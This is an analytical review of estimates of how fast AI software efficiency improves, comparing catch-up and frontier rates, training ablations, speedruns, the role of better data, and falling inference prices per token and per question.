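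Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute. They measured how quickly horizons rise with compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated software progress at about 3.5x a year. The fit was good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

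### The cheapest model at each level

Tracking the least compute needed for a given capability requires fewer assumptions. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using about 80 models released between 2023 and 2025. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI, and the scores came from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of 12 score levels, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a trend line to them.

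The median rate across the levels was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57x, which is the source of the "60×" in his title. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2.1x to 30,000x. The highest comes from a series that starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used far more compute than that score required, not because software improved tenfold in a week.

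Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models, which makes the result easier to check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40x reduction in compute per year. However, the newer model costs more to run because its price per token is similar and it generates far more tokens before answering. Part of its apparent efficiency comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

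*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar calculation using its own capability scores. The rates range from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The study uses this only as a check on its main result because each line depends on so few models. Scher replies that the main result has no more data behind it, since it relies on 12 Llama models for k.

### Catch-up and frontier rates

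| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons and two model families | 3.5x | 2–40x (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1–50x across model families |
| Scher, catch-up | Least compute at 12 score levels, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2.1–30,000x across levels |
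| Scher, overall view of catch-up | Judgement | 20x | 2–200x (80%) |
| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

Ho's best guess dates from February 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

The catch-up estimates are several times higher than those that try to measure software's contribution at the frontier. Some of the gap is real, because Scher deliberately includes distilled models. But distillation doesn't obviously explain all of it. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* added distilled models to its main analysis, the estimate stayed close to 5x.

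Scher's weighted average also depends on the choice of starting models. It falls from 57x to 44x without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, while the median stays at 16x. Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had argued in a discussion of the results that these two models were easier to catch up with than GPT, Claude or Gemini because they were inefficient for their size. After Scher reran the analysis without them, Shah accepted that they did not drive the result.

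Scher and Shah still disagree, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, to fall 20x over the following year. Shah's forecast implied a fall of about 13x, although he thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress. Both considered 3x too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

A forecast of frontier capabilities should use the lower rates. If training compute grows 5x a year and software progress is 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year. Using Scher's 20x for software would raise that to 100x, but most of the difference would come from savings available only to developers behind the frontier.

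### Weaknesses in the data

Few models have known compute, which affects every estimate in the table. Most of Scher's lines are based on two to eight models, and closed models are often missing. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but there is no reliable estimate of its compute. If o1 were in the data, Grok 3 might not be the starting point for that level, and the line would then be less steep.

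Errors in the compute estimates do not cancel out, because the catch-up method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate. A model whose compute is underestimated tenfold can therefore set the trend, while an estimate ten times too high usually has no effect because the method doesn't select that model. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200x a year, largely because of a few mistaken entries in the compute database.

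Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them much at anything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers have reported scores with those on which they have not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but developers could still be improving models faster at the general kinds of task that benchmarks measure, such as mathematics, than at ordinary work. The test would not detect that, because scores would rise on both groups of benchmarks.

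Post-training improves benchmark scores, but most compute estimates leave out the compute it uses. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of models in his data, which would make the omission harmless. The omission is harder to dismiss for newer models. Grok 4 used a large amount of post-training compute, and OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. For such models, part of the measured software gain comes from this uncounted compute.

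Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more technical problem with the scaling-law method. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. In practice, some have better methods than others, and each laboratory chooses how much data and compute to use based partly on how good its methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the method underestimates software progress because it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from data. It overestimates progress if better methods let laboratories manage with less data.

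In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when data and hidden software quality had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Some evidence suggests that the actual bias is upward. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β (the benefit from more data) of about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in using data is β_year ÷ β, so if β is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high.

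The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, not to the yearly factor. If the whole estimate needed the same correction, 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x. Whitfill presents this as a first rough calculation, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. A rate of 1.13x would also be hard to reconcile with the GPT-3 comparison, because it implies a total gain of only 1.9x between 2020 and 2025. Ho's minimum is about 40x, though that comparison also includes gains from post-training. The objection is a good reason to extend the range downward, but not to adopt 1.13x as the estimate.

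The estimates agree that the rate is probably several times a year, but they are not independent. Most rely on Epoch AI's compute data, and nearly all attribute to software whatever progress compute doesn't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two figures from other sources that lend some support: a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see unpublished results, and a figure of about 3x derived from the prices of running models.

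The higher estimates are also hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, and the two models have broadly similar designs. Yet at Ho's best guess of 10x a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Ho thinks the most likely explanations are better data and innovations that save more compute in larger training runs, but he isn't sure that they account for the full gain.

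### Has progress accelerated?

Estimates for 2023 to 2025 are mostly higher than the 3x baseline for 2012 to 2023, but this is weak evidence of acceleration. The 3x figure comes from measuring how well models predict text after pre-training, while the later studies use benchmarks that also reward post-training, so the higher estimates could reflect faster progress, the change in what was measured, or both.

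Ho and colleagues compared the rate of software progress in their data before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 to see whether it had changed. Software improved faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up but could not rule out a smaller one.

Capability scores show a clearer change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models' scores rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. For scale, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.56 units apart. The study assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so a faster rise in scores would be acceleration in the strict sense.

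When the researchers ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. The change in the real data also fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold.

The ECI has kept rising since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A single score doesn't show differences between skills. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. An index with more mathematics benchmarks would show faster recent progress than one with more programming benchmarks.

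METR's time horizons show a similar change over a similar period. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year, but METR's researchers noted a possible shift in 2024 to doubling every four months, or 8x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites the shift as support for its own finding, while Whitfill and colleagues treat growth over the whole period as steady. Capability scores predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so the two measures may reflect the same change.

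That event was probably the arrival of reasoning models. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, also predicted that training models for independent, multi-step work would make time horizons grow faster than they had between 2019 and 2024.

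Faster growth in capability does not prove that software efficiency is improving faster. With the study's central value of k, 0.168, the capability trend before April 2024 implies that effective compute grew about 8x a year, and the later trend implies about 60x. If training compute grew 5x a year throughout, everything else grew 1.6x a year before the change and 12x afterwards. With the alternative value of k, 0.22, the same calculation gives no growth before the change and 4.6x a year afterwards. It is implausible that software made no progress before 2024, and the figures are too sensitive to k to measure acceleration.

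"Everything else" also includes more than software. Reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, and developers put more resources into post-training that the compute estimates omit. Both can raise scores without reducing the total compute needed for a capability.

A one-off improvement can also look like a faster trend for a while. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved efficiency by roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If that gain applied across the index, it would add about 0.39 capability units. The trend after April 2024 is 0.34 units a year faster than the earlier one, so one improvement of this size could account for more than a year of the extra growth. To sustain the faster rate, developers would have to keep finding gains of similar size.

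There is nevertheless some evidence that software has improved faster recently. In a February 2026 essay, Ho notes that capabilities had kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks software progress may have sped up. Uncounted post-training and inference compute could explain some of the rise in capabilities, but developers haven't published the figures needed to tell how much.

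Even a real increase in the rate of software progress might depend on growth in compute. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the available compute limits how quickly they can do so. Software efficiency then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using these projections, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The result depends on their assumption that compute limits progress and the supply of human or AI researchers does not.

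## Training experiments that trace the gains

The design changes between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look too small to explain the millionfold gain in efficiency that a rate of 10x a year implies. Both models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 in which each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. As Anson Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only part of its network for each token. It also uses newer methods for relating tokens to each other and for tracking their order.

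*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the source of such gains by training small models with and without major innovations from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000x for that period. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revision in November 2026 changed several of its numbers.

### Undoing the innovations one at a time

The researchers trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A modern Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP, roughly 500 billion times less than Grok 4's estimated training compute.

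| Newer method | Older method | What it controls | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | Where the network rescales its signals | 1.87x |
| AdamW | SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | How the model tracks word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | The function inside each layer | 1.17x |
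| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | How the network rescales its signals | 1.09x |
| Cosine or linear schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | How the learning rate changes over time | under 1.05x |

These gains overlap. The researchers also built a "retro" Transformer with four of the newer components removed. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version should be 3.55x as efficient, but it was only 1.33x as efficient. They compare the problem to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Forecasters who multiply gains from separate papers are likely to overestimate progress for the same reason.

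The study did not test mixtures of experts, better datasets or better tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens). Published estimates of their gains are about 2x, 3x and 1.6x respectively. Even including these and the switch from older networks to Transformers, the total gain at this scale is under 100x. The historical estimate is more than 200 times as large.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

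The older networks were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of what they have read. The researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million to see how the gap between the two designs changes with compute. They estimated that no model could get its loss below 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest.

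The remaining loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.093 for Transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs, so doubling the compute removes about 6.2% of it for a Transformer but only 4.5% for an LSTM. As compute grows, an LSTM therefore needs an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss. By contrast, the gap between the modern and retro Transformers stayed nearly constant as compute grew, as did the gap between AdamW and SGD.

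The study also calculates, without training any models, the gain from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the Chinchilla paper that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The old advice did little harm in small runs, but it left models with too little data as runs grew. The study calculates that the correction gave a 3.7x gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the largest runs of 2023, and nearly 10x at about 10^23.

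In the first version of the paper, the total gain over an LSTM reached 21,400x by 2025. The move from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributed 846x, and Chinchilla's correction contributed nearly 10x. These two scale-dependent gains made up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The revision lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x, the product of 352x for the move to Transformers, 3.7x for Chinchilla and 2.6x for everything else. That is about 2.1x a year over 11 years. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000x is about 6.5 times as large as the revised total.

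Part of the measured yearly gain in software efficiency can therefore come from an old change whose benefit grows as models get larger. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a developer that switches to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only makes its models larger, yet by 2025 its software appears to have become ten times more efficient.

The measured rate also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant 2x advantage over ordinary Transformers, which amounts to no yearly progress.

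That constant 2x may be too low. Forethought points to *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates that mixtures of experts are 7x as efficient at 10^22 FLOP, and to *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates 20x at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. If they are right, an even larger share of past software progress depended on larger training runs.

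### Extending the line

A simple calculation shows how small measured gains become very large ones. It assumes that the gain over an LSTM grows as a power of the Transformer's training compute. The exponent is the logarithm of the growth in the gain, divided by the logarithm of the growth in compute. With the first version's measurements, it is:

log(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ log(3 × 10^16 ÷ 10^15) ≈ 0.42

| | First version | Revision |
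|---|---|---|
| Measured gain at about 10^15 FLOP (loss of 5.3) | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| Measured gain at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP (loss of 4.4) | 26x | 29x |
| Exponent implied by these two points | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gain at 10^23 FLOP if the line continues | 14,000x | 9,000x |

The last two rows illustrate how sensitive the extrapolation is to the ratio between the two measured gains. They are not findings of the study, which fits its curves to many training runs. The revision raised both measured gains but reduced their ratio, and the smaller ratio alone lowers the extrapolated gain at 10^23 FLOP by about a third.

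The LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 FLOP and the Transformer experiments at about 10^18, so any figure for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation of five or six orders of magnitude. The revision's sensitivity checks put the total gain for 2023 between 485x and 35,860x, or between 17x and 2.16 million x with looser assumptions.

Training settings also matter a great deal. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Other sources give somewhat lower estimates where the extrapolation is shorter. The first version put the advantage of Transformers in 2017 at about 91x, compared with 60x from Ho and colleagues and 20–50x from Sanderson and colleagues at around 10^19 FLOP. The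 evidence that a scale-dependent gain exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size in the largest runs.

If growth in training compute fell from 4.5x a year to 1.55x, slightly more than cheaper chips alone would provide, the same exponent implies that the scale-dependent part of software progress would fall from 4.5^0.42 = 1.9x a year to 1.55^0.42 = 1.2x. With the revision's exponent, it would fall from 1.8x to 1.2x. With the original exponent, the combined growth of compute and scale-dependent software would slow from about 8.5x a year to 1.9x, even if researchers kept finding new ideas as quickly as before.

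### Speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, tracks software progress with scale held constant. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. In the main contest the model can use about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each record comes with its code and training curves, which commercial developers rarely publish.

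Efficiency at this size has improved by about 1.6x a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30x between 2019 and 2026, with no contribution from better data. Changes to the architecture account for the largest share of the speedrun's gains. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer calculations. Faster code and better use of the chips added only about 1.1x between 2024 and 2026, probably because the starting program was already highly optimised. As an example of this kind of gain, Byrnes cites a record holder who got a 9% speed-up just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training.

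The techniques save about as much compute in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in the small one, or slightly less. None of these savings depends on scale as strongly as those from the switch to Transformers, and contestants have an incentive to use tricks that work only at the competition's model size. But according to *AutoData* (2026), the speedruns also produced the training method Muon, which now rivals AdamW in large-scale training.

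A related project, nanochat, lets developers change the training data as well. *AutoData* reports that switching from one public text collection, FineWeb-Edu, to another, ClimbMix, cut the time needed to reach the target score by about 27%. That gain of nearly 1.4x is larger than the combined gain from the four newer components of the modern Transformer in the experiments above.

Nanochat matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall in cost over seven years might break down:

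| Possible source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8x |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5x |

He chose these numbers to fit the known total, so they show that his account is possible but are not measurements. Excluding hardware prices, they imply software progress of 100x, or 1.9x a year. Data would supply 45% of that on a logarithmic scale.

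### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a separate source of progress. By his account, Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, almost entirely because of its data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to the tasks developers use to test their models. Millidge also points to laboratories' spending on expert-written examples. He put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each.

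Distillation could save an especially large amount of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the training of BERT itself.

Byrnes reaches a similar view by excluding gains from data. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's correction, have produced a gain of less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models, but his figure is compatible with the speedruns' 1.6x a year, given how rough both numbers are.

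Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute as a test. Patel and Han ran such an experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

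Better data produced a 12x gain in efficiency, and better model recipes produced a 3.7x gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined. As in the earlier experiments, making both changes together gave less than the product of the separate gains, which is 44x. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by only about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year.

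This is good evidence for Millidge at small scale, but the choice of benchmarks probably favours data, because filtered educational text closely resembles the test questions. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older Reddit-based one, presumably because so much of it had little to do with those questions. The ranking might be quite different on a programming test. Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable or reducing their need for memory. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit.

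The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trains every model on the same data and measures loss, so better data cannot affect its results. The 22,000x estimate also uses loss on fixed texts, and training on more mathematics exercises would do little to help a model predict old Wikipedia articles. Scale-dependence is therefore the more natural explanation of that estimate, while better data is a stronger explanation of the higher rates measured on benchmarks.

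It is less clear whether data can explain all of those higher rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), who claimed a 10x gain for their best dataset but found most common web datasets within a factor of three of each other at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Differences of that size cannot account for a millionfold gain. Synthetic data and distillation might add much more, but neither experiment tested them, and Ho notes that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude them.

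Data gains may also shrink as training runs grow. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb more text of lower quality. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that developers of large models must repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns from this repetition, so the value of cleaner data depends on the compute budget. Forethought cites a stronger claim from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. But Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that choosing the right examples can make performance improve faster as a dataset grows. The experiments at 10^19 FLOP do not show which effect is stronger in a run ten million times larger.

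### If compute growth slows

If scale-dependence explains most of the past gains, slower growth in compute would slow measured software progress almost automatically. Forethought compares the 21,400x gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155x gain that remains if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time of software efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155x gain came from the switch away from LSTMs, which developers made years ago. Without another change that important, progress at constant compute would be even slower.

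Developers would also find it harder to discover the next such change. An experiment at 10^15 FLOP would have shown the Transformer's advantage as less than tenfold, with little sign of how large it would become. Epoch AI also reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small experiments but failed in large ones. A laboratory that cannot run larger tests would therefore miss some good ideas and waste effort on bad ones. Forethought adds that the historical rate may overstate or understate future progress, since many unknown algorithms could first become useful at some future scale of compute.

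Better data depends less directly on the size of training runs, so developers could keep commissioning expert examples and building practice environments for their models even if compute stopped growing. This may already have happened in part, since Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation for the improvement in capabilities during 2025, when training compute grew little. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and repeatedly filtering a fixed archive must eventually stop producing gains. Expert data does not have this limit, but developers must pay for it in each new subject. Synthetic data could be cheaper, and its value at the frontier is the largest unknown. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow rapid progress by automated researchers without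 stopping it.

If compute stopped growing, the experiments suggest that software would improve by perhaps 1.3x to 2x a year, well below the 3x to 10x that most studies of released models suggest. The lower end is Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms alone, and the upper end roughly matches Forethought's 13-month doubling time. The speedruns and the experiment by Patel and Han both give about 1.6x. None of these figures includes reasoning training or other post-training, so the true rate could be higher, particularly for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where developers can generate problems and check answers automatically.

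## Price records for running models

Most users pay only to run models, and the companies that sell access publish a price per million tokens. Analysts can therefore track the price of a given capability by finding the cheapest model that has it at each date. In an essay for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) did this and compared the result with the falling price of DNA sequencing.

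Of the AI records, the price of reaching a given test score looks most like a cost-per-genome curve, because both track the dollars needed for a fixed result. The comparison is imperfect because two models with the same score can differ in most other ways, while one human genome is much the same product as another. Token prices also depend on the seller's profit or loss. The price curves measure only catch-up progress, meaning how fast a result that earlier models already achieved gets cheaper.

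### Price per token at a fixed score

In an earlier study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI used the scores of well-known models as thresholds. For each threshold, it listed the models that later reached it at a record-low price per token and fitted an exponential trend to their prices. The fitted price declines ranged from 9x to 900x per year. GPQA Diamond, which appears in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

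| Score to match | Starting price per million tokens | Last record low | Fitted yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 9x |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40x |
| GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA Diamond | $15.00, November 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 46x |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 900x |

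The three GPQA lines end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, so the difference between 40x and 900x comes from where they start. The GPT-4o line has only four models and covers seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. The 900x figure comes from extending that trend to a full year.

Across all 21 trend lines, the median fall in fitted prices is about 50x a year. The median is about 16x for the eleven lines that start before November 2023 and about 200x for the ten that start later. The later lines may be steeper because they cover only the first months after a model reaches a given level of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level falls 75x a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. The later lines would therefore be steeper even if prices for new levels fell no faster than they did for old ones. Epoch AI also warns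 that the fastest falls are recent and may not persist.

### Price per question

A price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. If the price per token halves but a new model writes ten times as many tokens before answering, each answer costs five times as much. This matters most for reasoning models.

Roodman and Bye avoid the problem by estimating the cost of each benchmark question. They estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by an average of 13x a year. It fell by 7x to 10x a year for games and 16x to 19x for mathematics. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold reduction.

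The essay states the 13x rate for the past five years, but detailed price data cover only the last three. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the earlier part of the curve is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. The rate is also an average over performance levels of different ages. New levels keep entering the data when their prices are falling fastest, so the average can stay at 13x even though the price of each level falls more slowly as it ages.

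*The Price of Progress* also multiplies prices by the tokens each model used. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The main analysis, which leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, estimates that the price of running a benchmark at a constant score fell 5x to 10x a year. Including the omitted models reduces that rate by almost half.

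### Removing hardware and competition

To estimate how much of this fall came from better software, *The Price of Progress* treats it as a product:

fall in price = software gain × hardware gain × effect of competition

Competition keeps the prices of open-weight models close to their costs, while developers of closed models can charge more. The study therefore attributes the fall in open-model prices mostly to technical progress, and divides the rate of price decline for closed models by the rate for open models to estimate the effect of competition. Dividing the open-model rate by the rate of decline in hardware prices leaves about 3x a year from software improvements.

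To illustrate the subtraction with round numbers chosen to match that result, suppose that closed-model prices fall 7x a year, open-model prices fall 4.2x and hardware becomes 1.4x cheaper. Competition then accounts for 7 ÷ 4.2 = 1.7x, and software for 4.2 ÷ 1.4 = 3x. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 56% of the total fall, competition 26% and hardware 17%.

Errors in the other two terms carry over into the software estimate. Hardware may be improving faster for running models than calculations per dollar suggest. If hardware had become 2x better value for running models, the same numbers would leave only 2.1x for software. The method also assumes that profit margins on open models stay roughly constant.

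"Software" here covers everything else that makes a task cheaper to run, including better data, distillation and mixtures of experts. The software figure is close to the 3x baseline for training, but the two measure different things. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which raises training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. The similarity therefore only weakly supports the training estimate.

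There is some direct evidence of competition. *The Price of Progress* finds a sudden drop in closed-model prices at GPQA scores between 40% and 60%, but no matching drop for open models. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that the prices of openly licensed models fall more slowly and evenly than prices overall. That paper suggests that cheap open models may have pulled down the prices of later closed models.

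### The whole market and the completed task

Studies of the cheapest model at each capability level track the lowest price available. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the wider market, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks.

The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year, because sellers rarely change them. Zhu's main index is hedonic, meaning it estimates how prices vary with quality and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. It fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. That is a factor of 1.7 a year, and other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give 1.4 to 2.4. The average list price rose slightly, but buyers gained because new models offered more capability at similar prices.

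Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between 1.7x and 13x. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only 1.6x a year. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3x a year. Several models had already passed both thresholds in January 2025, so these series may have missed the steep early stage that Roodman and Bye describe. The series also measure price per token, so they miss any saving from models that need fewer tokens.

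For completed tasks, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result depends on the period and method:

| Start of series (all end in July 2026) | Method | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | All months together | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | Seven-month windows | +120% | −15% to +475% |
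| March 2026 | Thirteen-month windows | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The data are compatible with either a large rise or a large fall. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so it can't be used to test the 13x estimate. There is good evidence that the cheapest way to answer a benchmark question has become much cheaper, but there is no reliable estimate yet of how the cost of the average task has changed.

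### Capability per parameter

Smaller models are one reason for the lower prices. A model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic for each token and needs less memory, so it costs less to run. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in a later version in November 2025, measures how much capability developers get from each parameter:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ the model's actual parameters

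A model with 5 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 10 billion has a density of 2. Under the law, the highest density among released models grows exponentially. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports a fit to 29 open models with a doubling time of about 3.3 months, or 12x growth a year. Density depends on the chosen reference models and the benchmarks used to compare models.

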